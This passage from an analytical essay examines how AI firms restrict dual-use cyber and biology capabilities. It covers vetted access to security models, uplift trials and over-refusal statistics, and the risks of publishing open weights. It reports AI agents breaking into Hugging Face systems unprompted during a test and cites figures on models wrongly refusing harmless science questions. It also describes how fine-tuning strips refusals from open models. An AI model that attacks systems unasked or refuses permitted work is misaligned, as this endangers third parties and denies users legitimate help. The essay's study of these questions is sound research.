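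In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

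The US government made some of the later decisions. It used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's successor model, Mythos 5, and later approved access for a set of American organisations, according to announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. American officials had earlier used export rules against the Liberator's gun files, and Dutch officials had used them to delay Fouchier's paper on bird flu.

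OpenAI planned to sell Astra to ordinary customers but to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work. More defenders would later get that access through Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards are meant to catch the requests that the model fails to refuse.

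Vetting customers does not stop a model from attacking someone when no customer has asked it to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then built decoy targets to see whether its models would do something similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This kind of harm, like an accidental escape from a virus laboratory, does not depend on a recipient's choice, so it calls for controls on the developer's own work as well as on access.

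Both companies have widened access since October 2026. Anthropic now has three levels of access for vetted security workers and offered them Mythos 5.2 in November. It sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. It rates this model Critical too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that access began with selected customers in Daybreak Red, the programme's tier for people who test systems by attacking them.

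### Defenders left off the list

The main objection to these restrictions is that they keep a valuable tool from people who need it for defence. Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The roughly 200 organisations it had invited by June were at most about 0.1% of that number. Choosing the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people is sensible, but it favours companies that already have large security teams over a small clinic or the volunteer who maintains software the clinic uses.

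Vetted defenders also complain about the restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many faced high refusal rates from the leading models, and OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would at first obstruct legitimate work more than it wanted. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

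Defenders can be priced out of using a model even when the company is willing to give them access. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress as it used more tokens, up to the test's limit of 100 million per attempt. At launch prices, 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. A small organisation may be outspent under any access policy. Prices are falling, though, and the same number of tokens costs between $800 and $4,000 with Mythos 5.2. Lower prices help defenders with small budgets, but they also help any attackers who get access.

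The companies have commercial reasons to control who gets the models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive security a critical source of revenue. A company that sells to the customers it judges trustworthy may exclude too many defenders with little money, or admit a doubtful customer who pays well. This is similar to Kantrowitz's worry that insiders gain power by controlling secret material.

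### When a head start is worth more than equal access

Anthropic replies that a head start protects more people than equal access would. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If the makers of the most widely used software could fix their worst flaws first, attackers would find fewer left when they got such models.

This partly answers the objection, because defenders without access to the model also benefit. If attackers lack the model too, the small clinic is no worse off than before, and it gets better patches for the software it shares with everyone else. With equal access, the clinic could search its own systems for vulnerabilities, but criminals could search them too and might be better at it. The restrictions leave the clinic worse off only if attackers already have something comparable, or if the clinic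 fails to install the patches and attackers learn about the vulnerabilities from them.

The size of the benefit depends on how fast people can fix the flaws the models find. Suppose that widely used software contains 1,000 serious flaws, that defenders fix a steady number each week, and that attackers who have the model can exploit every remaining flaw. Each week that a flaw stays open while attackers have the model counts as one flaw-week of exposure.

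| Flaws fixed per week | Exposure with equal access | Exposure after a 20-week head start | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12,500 flaw-weeks | 500 flaw-weeks | 96% |
| 5 | 100,000 flaw-weeks | 81,000 flaw-weeks | 19% |

Defenders who make repairs quickly fix 800 flaws before attackers arrive and the rest within five more weeks, but with slow repairs 900 flaws remain at that point and the head start makes little difference. The calculation also assumes that equal access would not speed up repairs. If thousands more defenders could raise the rate from 5 a week to 10, equal access would produce 50,000 flaw-weeks of exposure, less than the head start produces at 5 a week. So the argument for a head start is strongest where a few organisations can fix most of the important flaws themselves.

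Large companies that repair their own code seem able to move quickly. By late May, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated as high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning service that then ran on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

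Open-source maintainers have been much slower. A copy of Anthropic's dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026) shows that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The share with known patches doubled to about 12%, but the number without them tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day between those dates, and maintainers fixed about 3. At that pace of fixing, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

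That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, although this presumably left out flaws that still had no patch. But it acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. A more powerful way to find flaws would not help those maintainers much unless it also helped them fix flaws.

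Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has questioned whether the figures are reliable. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, but its detailed list showed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. He also found 18 flaws that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. If many of the remaining flaws are minor, both the backlog and the model are less dangerous than they look, and the case for restricting the model is weaker.

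Those 18 flaws also show a risk of holding reports back, because if maintainers can find the same flaws independently, attackers can too. Of 6,009 flaws that outside firms had confirmed by November, Anthropic had reported 1,862. Some of the others may be duplicates or too minor for anyone to fix, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish some details after 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise, down from 90. It will publish sooner if a patch comes out sooner, but will usually wait 30 days after the patch before giving full technical details. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also promises to extend deadlines for maintainers who are making progress and to send reports at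 a pace maintainers can manage. Shorter deadlines make sense if other people's models will soon find the same flaws. They could do harm when a volunteer needs two months to fix a flaw, since the deadline may pass before users have a patch to install.

A patch also works only after someone installs it, and Anthropic's dashboard does not count installations. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Glasswing, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. A bank with a full-time security team can test and install them quickly, but a clinic that updates its computers twice a year now has more known flaws that attackers can use. A head start for software makers could therefore leave the clinic less safe for a while.

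Better models also keep finding more flaws, whereas the illustration assumes a fixed number. After Mozilla had repaired Firefox with help from several generations of models, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more high-severity flaws. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla has fixed many of them, while The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that all have patches. Defenders who get one model early may therefore still be vulnerable to attackers using the next, unless they get that one early too.

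### Giving defenders repairs instead of models

Companies can help excluded defenders without giving them full control of a model. Since August, customers of Claude Security have been able to have Mythos 5 scan code they own and send back a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot tell it to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access. This form of tiered access allows finer control than a journal can offer, because a reader of a scientific paper can use its methods for anything. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws in one company's code may also describe flaws in open-source components that other companies use.

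The same announcement included $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Patch the Planet, which more than 30 open-source projects had agreed to join, according to ITPro. Since repairs are now the bottleneck, such help probably benefits users more per dollar than another powerful scanner would, though credits don't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking proposed patches.

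Small defenders can also apply for direct access now. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for a defensive tier if they have a paid account and government identification. The company aims to answer within two days. This tier covers checking whether a suspected flaw is real, but not developing exploits. Only organisations can apply for access to develop exploits, and a small testing firm without formal accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with professional certificates. The company can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

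These changes make the objection much weaker than it was in April, when a volunteer maintainer could get on the list only if Anthropic chose her. It still applies to defenders who cannot pay or prove their identity, and to those whose work requires them to show that a flaw is exploitable. The case for refusing these defenders weakens as comparable tools spread, because refusal stops fewer attackers but still leaves the defenders without the model. A company could therefore open older models to more people as attackers get comparable tools, and keep the strictest vetting for its newest models.

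## AI assistants that answer dangerous questions

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict what their models tell people about biology, chemistry and hacking. Most people use these models through a hosted assistant, which runs on the company's computers and responds to what each user types. The assistant can reach millions of strangers, like a leaflet, while responding to each person individually, as a teacher does in a private lesson.

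Unlike a leaflet, an AI assistant can help a user who gets stuck. If the user describes what went wrong or uploads a photograph of it, the assistant can suggest a correction, so it might convey some of the tacit knowledge that written instructions leave out. That could make it more useful than a leaflet to someone who already wants to do harm.

An AI assistant's provider takes part in every exchange, unlike a leaflet's author, who loses control of the leaflet once it is printed. The provider can refuse one request and answer the next, scan conversations for signs of danger, and close accounts. It has as many customers as the alcohol manufacturer in Volokh's comparison, but it deals with each one separately, as his shopkeeper does, so it can refuse a few criminals without refusing everyone.

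A human tutor may also learn what his pupil intends, as Christopher Arthur did before giving the lesson for which he was imprisoned. A user might tell an assistant what he intends, but often no employee will read the conversation, and a careful criminal will claim to be a student. Unless the provider asks people to prove who they are, it mostly has to judge the question rather than the person asking.

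### Novices in a laboratory

The case for refusing depends partly on uplift, which is how much a source of help raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of uplift in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

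The participants worked for eight weeks, four hours a day, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The result surprised many experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. On average, they predicted that 12% of people would complete all three tasks without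 AI and 27% would with it.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore also measured partial progress, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. In an analysis planned after the fact, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even reduced success, but a threefold improvement is unlikely. The same analysis gave an estimate of 1.3 for the whole core sequence, which is no sign that small gains at each step multiply over a long project, though in principle they could.

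The trial left out some of the work an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. An attacker could also be more patient or better at using AI than these volunteers, 40% of whom never uploaded an image.

### Better answers at a desk

A second study, also from February 2026, seems to point the other way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. They describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices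 with AI beat the experts.

The table puts some results from the two studies side by side.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: core sequence | 6.6% completed it | 5.2% completed it |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded |
| Computer: troubleshooting virology experiments | score of 5.1% | score of 27.7% |
| Computer: long virology problem, key paper supplied | score of 58.2% | score of 53.4% |

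Both results can be right, because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like. Beginners also struggle to notice wrong answers. When participants asked for help choosing pieces of DNA, the models often answered incorrectly, and people with AI requested the right materials no more often than people without it.

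The last row suggests another reason. In that exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on, and AI brought no measurable benefit. Perhaps AI helps novices largely by finding the right document, so it helps less once they have it. This is weak evidence, because some models refused to help with the exercise and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

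Neither study tested people with real training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong's team found no sign that experience mattered, but they checked this only for the cell-growing task, and all their participants were close to beginners.

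### Trials with newer models

The models in both studies are now well over a year old. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work, according to one of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. He proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. His plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which the provider of a hosted assistant can do.

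The trials with 2026 models have tested plans on paper. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans for catastrophic scenarios with AI than with the internet alone, scoring 0.64 out of 1 against 0.37. None of the plans seemed fully workable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's new model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. This design measures Beam's marginal risk over a model people already have, but it cannot show how much either model helps beyond internet access. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

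*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials since 2023. In two small laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants, AI gave no clear benefit. A trial of Claude Opus 4 that involved no laboratory work found a 2.53-fold uplift. Companies deciding what to withhold in late 2026 therefore have fairly good evidence that AI improves plans, but almost none about whether current models help people carry them out.

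### How developers decide what to withhold

Developers set thresholds in advance and ask whether each new model has crossed them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses two for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results.
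- CB-2: the model can stand in for the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon.

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, although it says it can't be fully confident either way. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2. The CB-2 judgment was harder for Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but still placed it below CB-2.

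OpenAI has a similar level, called High, for models that could meaningfully help people with basic training to create known biological or chemical threats. It put GPT-5.5 at this level.

Once a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic adds classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen and can block an answer. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards and grants exemptions to approved users. The company calls the remaining risk "low but still not negligible". It gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model, the same protections, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

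OpenAI varies its refusals with the user. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk. Notebookcheck reports that only trusted companies can use Astra's full biological abilities, through a programme called Trusted Access for Biology Research. This is tiered access again, but its advantage over the scheme that the World Health Organization couldn't make work in 2012 is that a provider can withdraw access from someone who misuses it, although that person keeps what they have already learned.

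No trial has yet shown that a novice with AI could build a weapon. The current evidence would probably not justify a criminal law, but a company needs less evidence to refuse a question, as an editor does to decline a leaflet, and it can reverse its policy the next month. The METR author also argues for acting early because good classifiers take months to build, and companies that start before the need is urgent have time to reduce the number of scientific questions their models wrongly refuse.

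### Legitimate questions refused

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, wrote 542 biology questions, sorted them by danger, and put each one to 52 models ten times. They think no ordinary user should get answers to 249 of the questions, and that only verified scientists should get answers to another 149. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many touch on dangerous subjects.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions that the team wanted refused, more than any other model, but it also wrongly refused 23.7% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly refused about one in five harmless questions. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, although some of them refused hardly any questions at all. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of those it should have.

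A biologist using Sonnet 4.6 would lose less than a quarter of her work, because the team chose many of the harmless questions for being close to dangerous ones, and most of the wrongful refusals were on those questions. For scientists who have not gone through verification, though, the figures understate the problem. The benchmark counts refusing to discuss dual-use research with an unverified user as a success, although most people who ask about such research are presumably scientists.

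When nearly all users are honest, even a classifier with a small error rate can block far more honest questions than dangerous ones. Suppose that people ask an assistant a million biology questions and ten come from would-be attackers. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers' questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop nine or ten dangerous questions and about 10,000 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would be similarly lopsided. Whether blocking so many honest questions is justified depends on what the answers contain. If a textbook contains the same information, a refusal only briefly delays students and attackers. Refusals do the most good when the information is hard to find, but that is also when they hinder honest researchers the most.

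With better safeguards, assistants can refuse dangerous questions while turning away fewer harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, a few weeks after their first test, the share of dangerous questions it refused had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless questions had barely changed. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their latest models refuse fewer harmless requests, but they rely on their own tests, which cover far more than biology.

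### Gatekeepers answerable to nobody

The main objection is that private companies now decide what people may learn, and nobody can hold them to account for refusing. A user may get only a polite sentence of refusal and no way to appeal, whereas a court that suppresses an article has to give reasons, as Judge Warren did.

The companies also write the rules they apply. Anthropic set its own thresholds, ran most of the tests on Opus 5 itself and decided what the results meant. It also changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on a site that tracks such documents, the earlier version covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording is more precise, but it also looks harder to meet, and no outsider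 had to approve it.

An AI assistant's refusals can also change without notice. Between May and July, the share of dangerous questions in the BioTIER test that GPT-5.5 refused fell from 67% to 52%. Someone who relied on either policy would have learned of the change only by asking the model such questions.

More troublingly, models may protect whoever makes the rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) gave models requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. In one case, a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censors. The models declined to help with 75.4% of these requests, often after acknowledging what was wrong with the rule. Few of the requests involved weapons, and AI models both wrote the cases and judged the answers, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, a model that refuses such requests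 would presumably have refused to help anyone shelter people escaping from slavery. Cases like this make Howard's critics distrust officials with power over dangerous persuasion.

The usual reply, that a refused user can go elsewhere, becomes weaker as refusals become more effective. For now, libraries are still open, and the 52 models differ enormously. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave some substantive answer to 95% of the questions that models were supposed to refuse, though the test didn't check whether the answers were right. But if honest users can switch models, so can attackers, and then refusals protect very little. Marshall's team wants companies to adopt common standards for this reason. If the team succeeds, when one company wrongly refuses a researcher, the others will probably refuse her too.

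The best approach is to keep the shared list of forbidden topics very short and let outsiders check how companies apply it. Marshall's team has set up a public tracker of how often models refuse both dangerous and harmless questions, which would show if a company became much too cautious. Navaie's rules for withheld research, which require written reasons and a review by new people, would suit disputes over verified access but not the millions of ordinary refusals a day. For those, it seems more practical to have an independent body audit a sample.

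Zhang's team suggests that a plausible wrong answer might waste a determined user's time, whereas a refusal prompts him to look elsewhere. That may be true of an attacker, but giving such answers would make accountability harder. A company that did this would also deceive every honest scientist it mistook for an attacker, and she might never discover it. After a refusal, she would at least know that she needs another source.

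### Whether AI output is speech

A legislature could take these decisions out of companies' hands by either requiring refusals or limiting them. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts only governments, so a user has no constitutional claim against a company that chooses to refuse her request. If a law required the refusal, courts would have to decide whether an AI model's answers are protected speech.

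The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the First Amendment does not protect what a model writes, because nobody is communicating when a model produces text. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends a similar view. Because developers build these models to be able to say almost anything, including things that no engineer at the company knows and no user believes, the article treats a model as a tool for expression, which gets some protection but less than speech itself. The article addresses a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

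Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had already argued for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They accept that a program has no rights of its own. They give some weight to its creators' rights, but rely more on its users' rights to hear and to speak. Listeners can have rights even when the speaker has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law burdened the people who wanted to read it.

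However, the propaganda in *Lamont* offered readers arguments, and a right to hear arguments need not include a right to instructions for making a weapon. Lawfare accepts that listeners have rights but argues that they lead only to intermediate scrutiny, the fairly lenient test that the Sixth Circuit applied to source code. Preventing mass deaths would easily count as an important purpose under that test. Critics can reply that a law forbidding answers on one subject restricts speech because of its content, which usually calls for a much stricter test. A ban limited to the most dangerous biological details could well survive either test, but the choice of test would matter for a law that also covered the dual-use questions virologists routinely ask.

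Lawfare also argues that help with such weapons would almost certainly fall into an unprotected category anyway, such as speech integral to a crime. This is less convincing because Arthur knew what his pupil was planning, while a provider answering a stranger usually does not know what that person intends.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and the company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. A federal judge in Florida let the company assert its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

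Salib's view could also help people who worry about gatekeepers. If an assistant's answers were the company's own speech, a law requiring it to answer verified researchers would resemble telling a newspaper what to print. If they aren't the company's speech, a legislature has more freedom to make companies explain refusals, allow appeals and offer fair terms of access. It would also have more freedom to require refusals, and listeners' rights would be the main protection against a government that wanted assistants to stay silent about its own conduct.

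## Publishing the weights of AI models

A company that hosts an AI model can make it refuse questions it used to answer. The company gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without the company's involvement.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains why a developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. The developer can ask websites to stop offering the file, but people who already have it can keep it and pass it on, as people do with files for printing guns. The developer usually can't see what they do with the model. Limiting the weights to approved people may also fail. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and someone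 leaked it within about a week.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals through further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to one of OpenAI's models. The altered version refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

For an attacker to use a published model that refuses dangerous requests, someone must choose to remove the refusals, and someone must choose to use the altered model in an attack. But one skilled person can remove the refusals and post the altered copy for everybody else, and "uncensored" versions of several open models are already online. An attacker who downloads one needs no skill in training models.

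### GPT-2 and the fears of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version of it. The company worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, an approach it called staged release.

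In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers working with it had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published a replica of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. By withholding its own version, OpenAI had delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months.

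OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2, which strayed off topic too often to be much use for propaganda, and people who favour open release often cite it as a false alarm. OpenAI was closer to right about the kind of harm language models could do. By 2025, Wallace and colleagues could cite reports of people using much better models to write phishing messages. The fact that a weak model did little damage is poor evidence about stronger ones, but the episode does show how soon others can copy a model once its developer has described it.

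### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues wanted both sides to argue about marginal risk, and proposed a test with six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
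6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, the first of which was fake sexual images of real people. Abusers had long made these with Photoshop, but open image models let people with no expertise make them, and users could adapt a model to depict a particular person. Some of the models run on a phone, so nobody can realistically withdraw them. Legal action can do more against people who distribute the images or the adapted models. They found that open models added considerably to this risk and had already harmed people.

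The second example was finding flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open ones. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. Since Mythos Preview and Astra, an analyst can't take either assumption for granted, so the test's 2024 result for hacking is out of date, though the test itself is still useful.

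Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to seven earlier studies of the dangers of open models and found only one complete. They concluded that the other six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that those studies were mistaken.

The test alone can't settle whether to publish, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits and covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. An unforeseen danger is worse in an open model because the developer can't withdraw the model when the danger appears. The result also depends on what the open model is compared with. An open model may add little to what a web search provides but a lot to what a hosted version of the same model provides, if the host catches most misuse. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosts catch most misuse, since people get around hosted safeguards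 too.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, published a report on open models. The report's chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out three options for the government: restrict publication, watch for unacceptable risks and prepare to respond, or leave developers alone and perhaps subsidise openness. Restrictions might keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and rival states. They would also slow research, including safety research, and would achieve little if other countries let their developers publish.

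NTIA also noted that rules based on a model's size can miss the models that do the most harm while covering large ones that do none. The US government was then concentrating on models with at least ten billion weights, but people were using much smaller ones to make fake sexual images, including images of children.

The agency recommended the middle option of continuous monitoring with no restrictions for the time being. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024. But if monitors find something dangerous in a model that is already public, they can only restrict the next one. Monitoring protects people much better if someone tests models before publication.

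### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open language model since GPT-2, it tested how dangerous the model could be made. Wallace and colleagues trained one version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, and another in hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

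In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The altered model generally scored higher than rival open models, but on most tests some open model already did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

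According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and decided that even the altered model had not reached the High level in either field. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. It was therefore willing to sell supervised access to abilities that it might not have been willing to publish as weights.

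Testing an altered model is much better than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests, since a determined attacker will not use the published version. The evidence is still incomplete because most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues also did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, though that omission would make gpt-oss look worse by comparison.

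A more serious limit is that the test measured only what OpenAI's methods could get out of the model in 2025. The weights will still be available in 2030 to people with better methods. A company can retest a hosted model each year and tighten its safeguards, but before publishing weights it has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet, so it needs a wider margin of safety.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

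A refusal only hides what a model knows. Some developers have tried to publish models that never learned the dangerous material.

Evo 2 is a model of DNA, trained on nine trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) announces that the model's developers have published everything, including the weights, code and training data. But they excluded viruses that infect people and other complex organisms from that data. When someone asked the model for human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

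The most thorough study of this approach in language models is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on data from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology. They then tested the models with questions about harmless facts related to biological weapons. The models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one form of the biology test.

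O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards had. But they could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a web search. A second safeguard blocked this, but combining further training with supplied documents defeated every defence the researchers tried. The researchers point out that a person who can search the web does not need a model to find such documents. The model might still help that person understand them.

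They also tried teaching the models false biology. Zhang's team had suggested that plausible wrong answers might waste an attacker's time, but here the false documents did not clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful. They calculate that an attack like the one O'Brien's team ran would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had already accepted that computing was cheap, but argued that good data would be the real obstacle, since the harmless research material and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to create. That argument is fair for practical know-how, which experts have to write down, but weaker for genetic sequences, because scientists already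 share many of them.

Maiwald and colleagues tested the filtering of sequence data on protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected their other predictions. As the models got bigger, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in nonviral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. Yet training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability, and this cost about $80 even for the largest model. Most of the loss was also in one family, the retroviruses, so the average overstates filtering's effect on other viruses.

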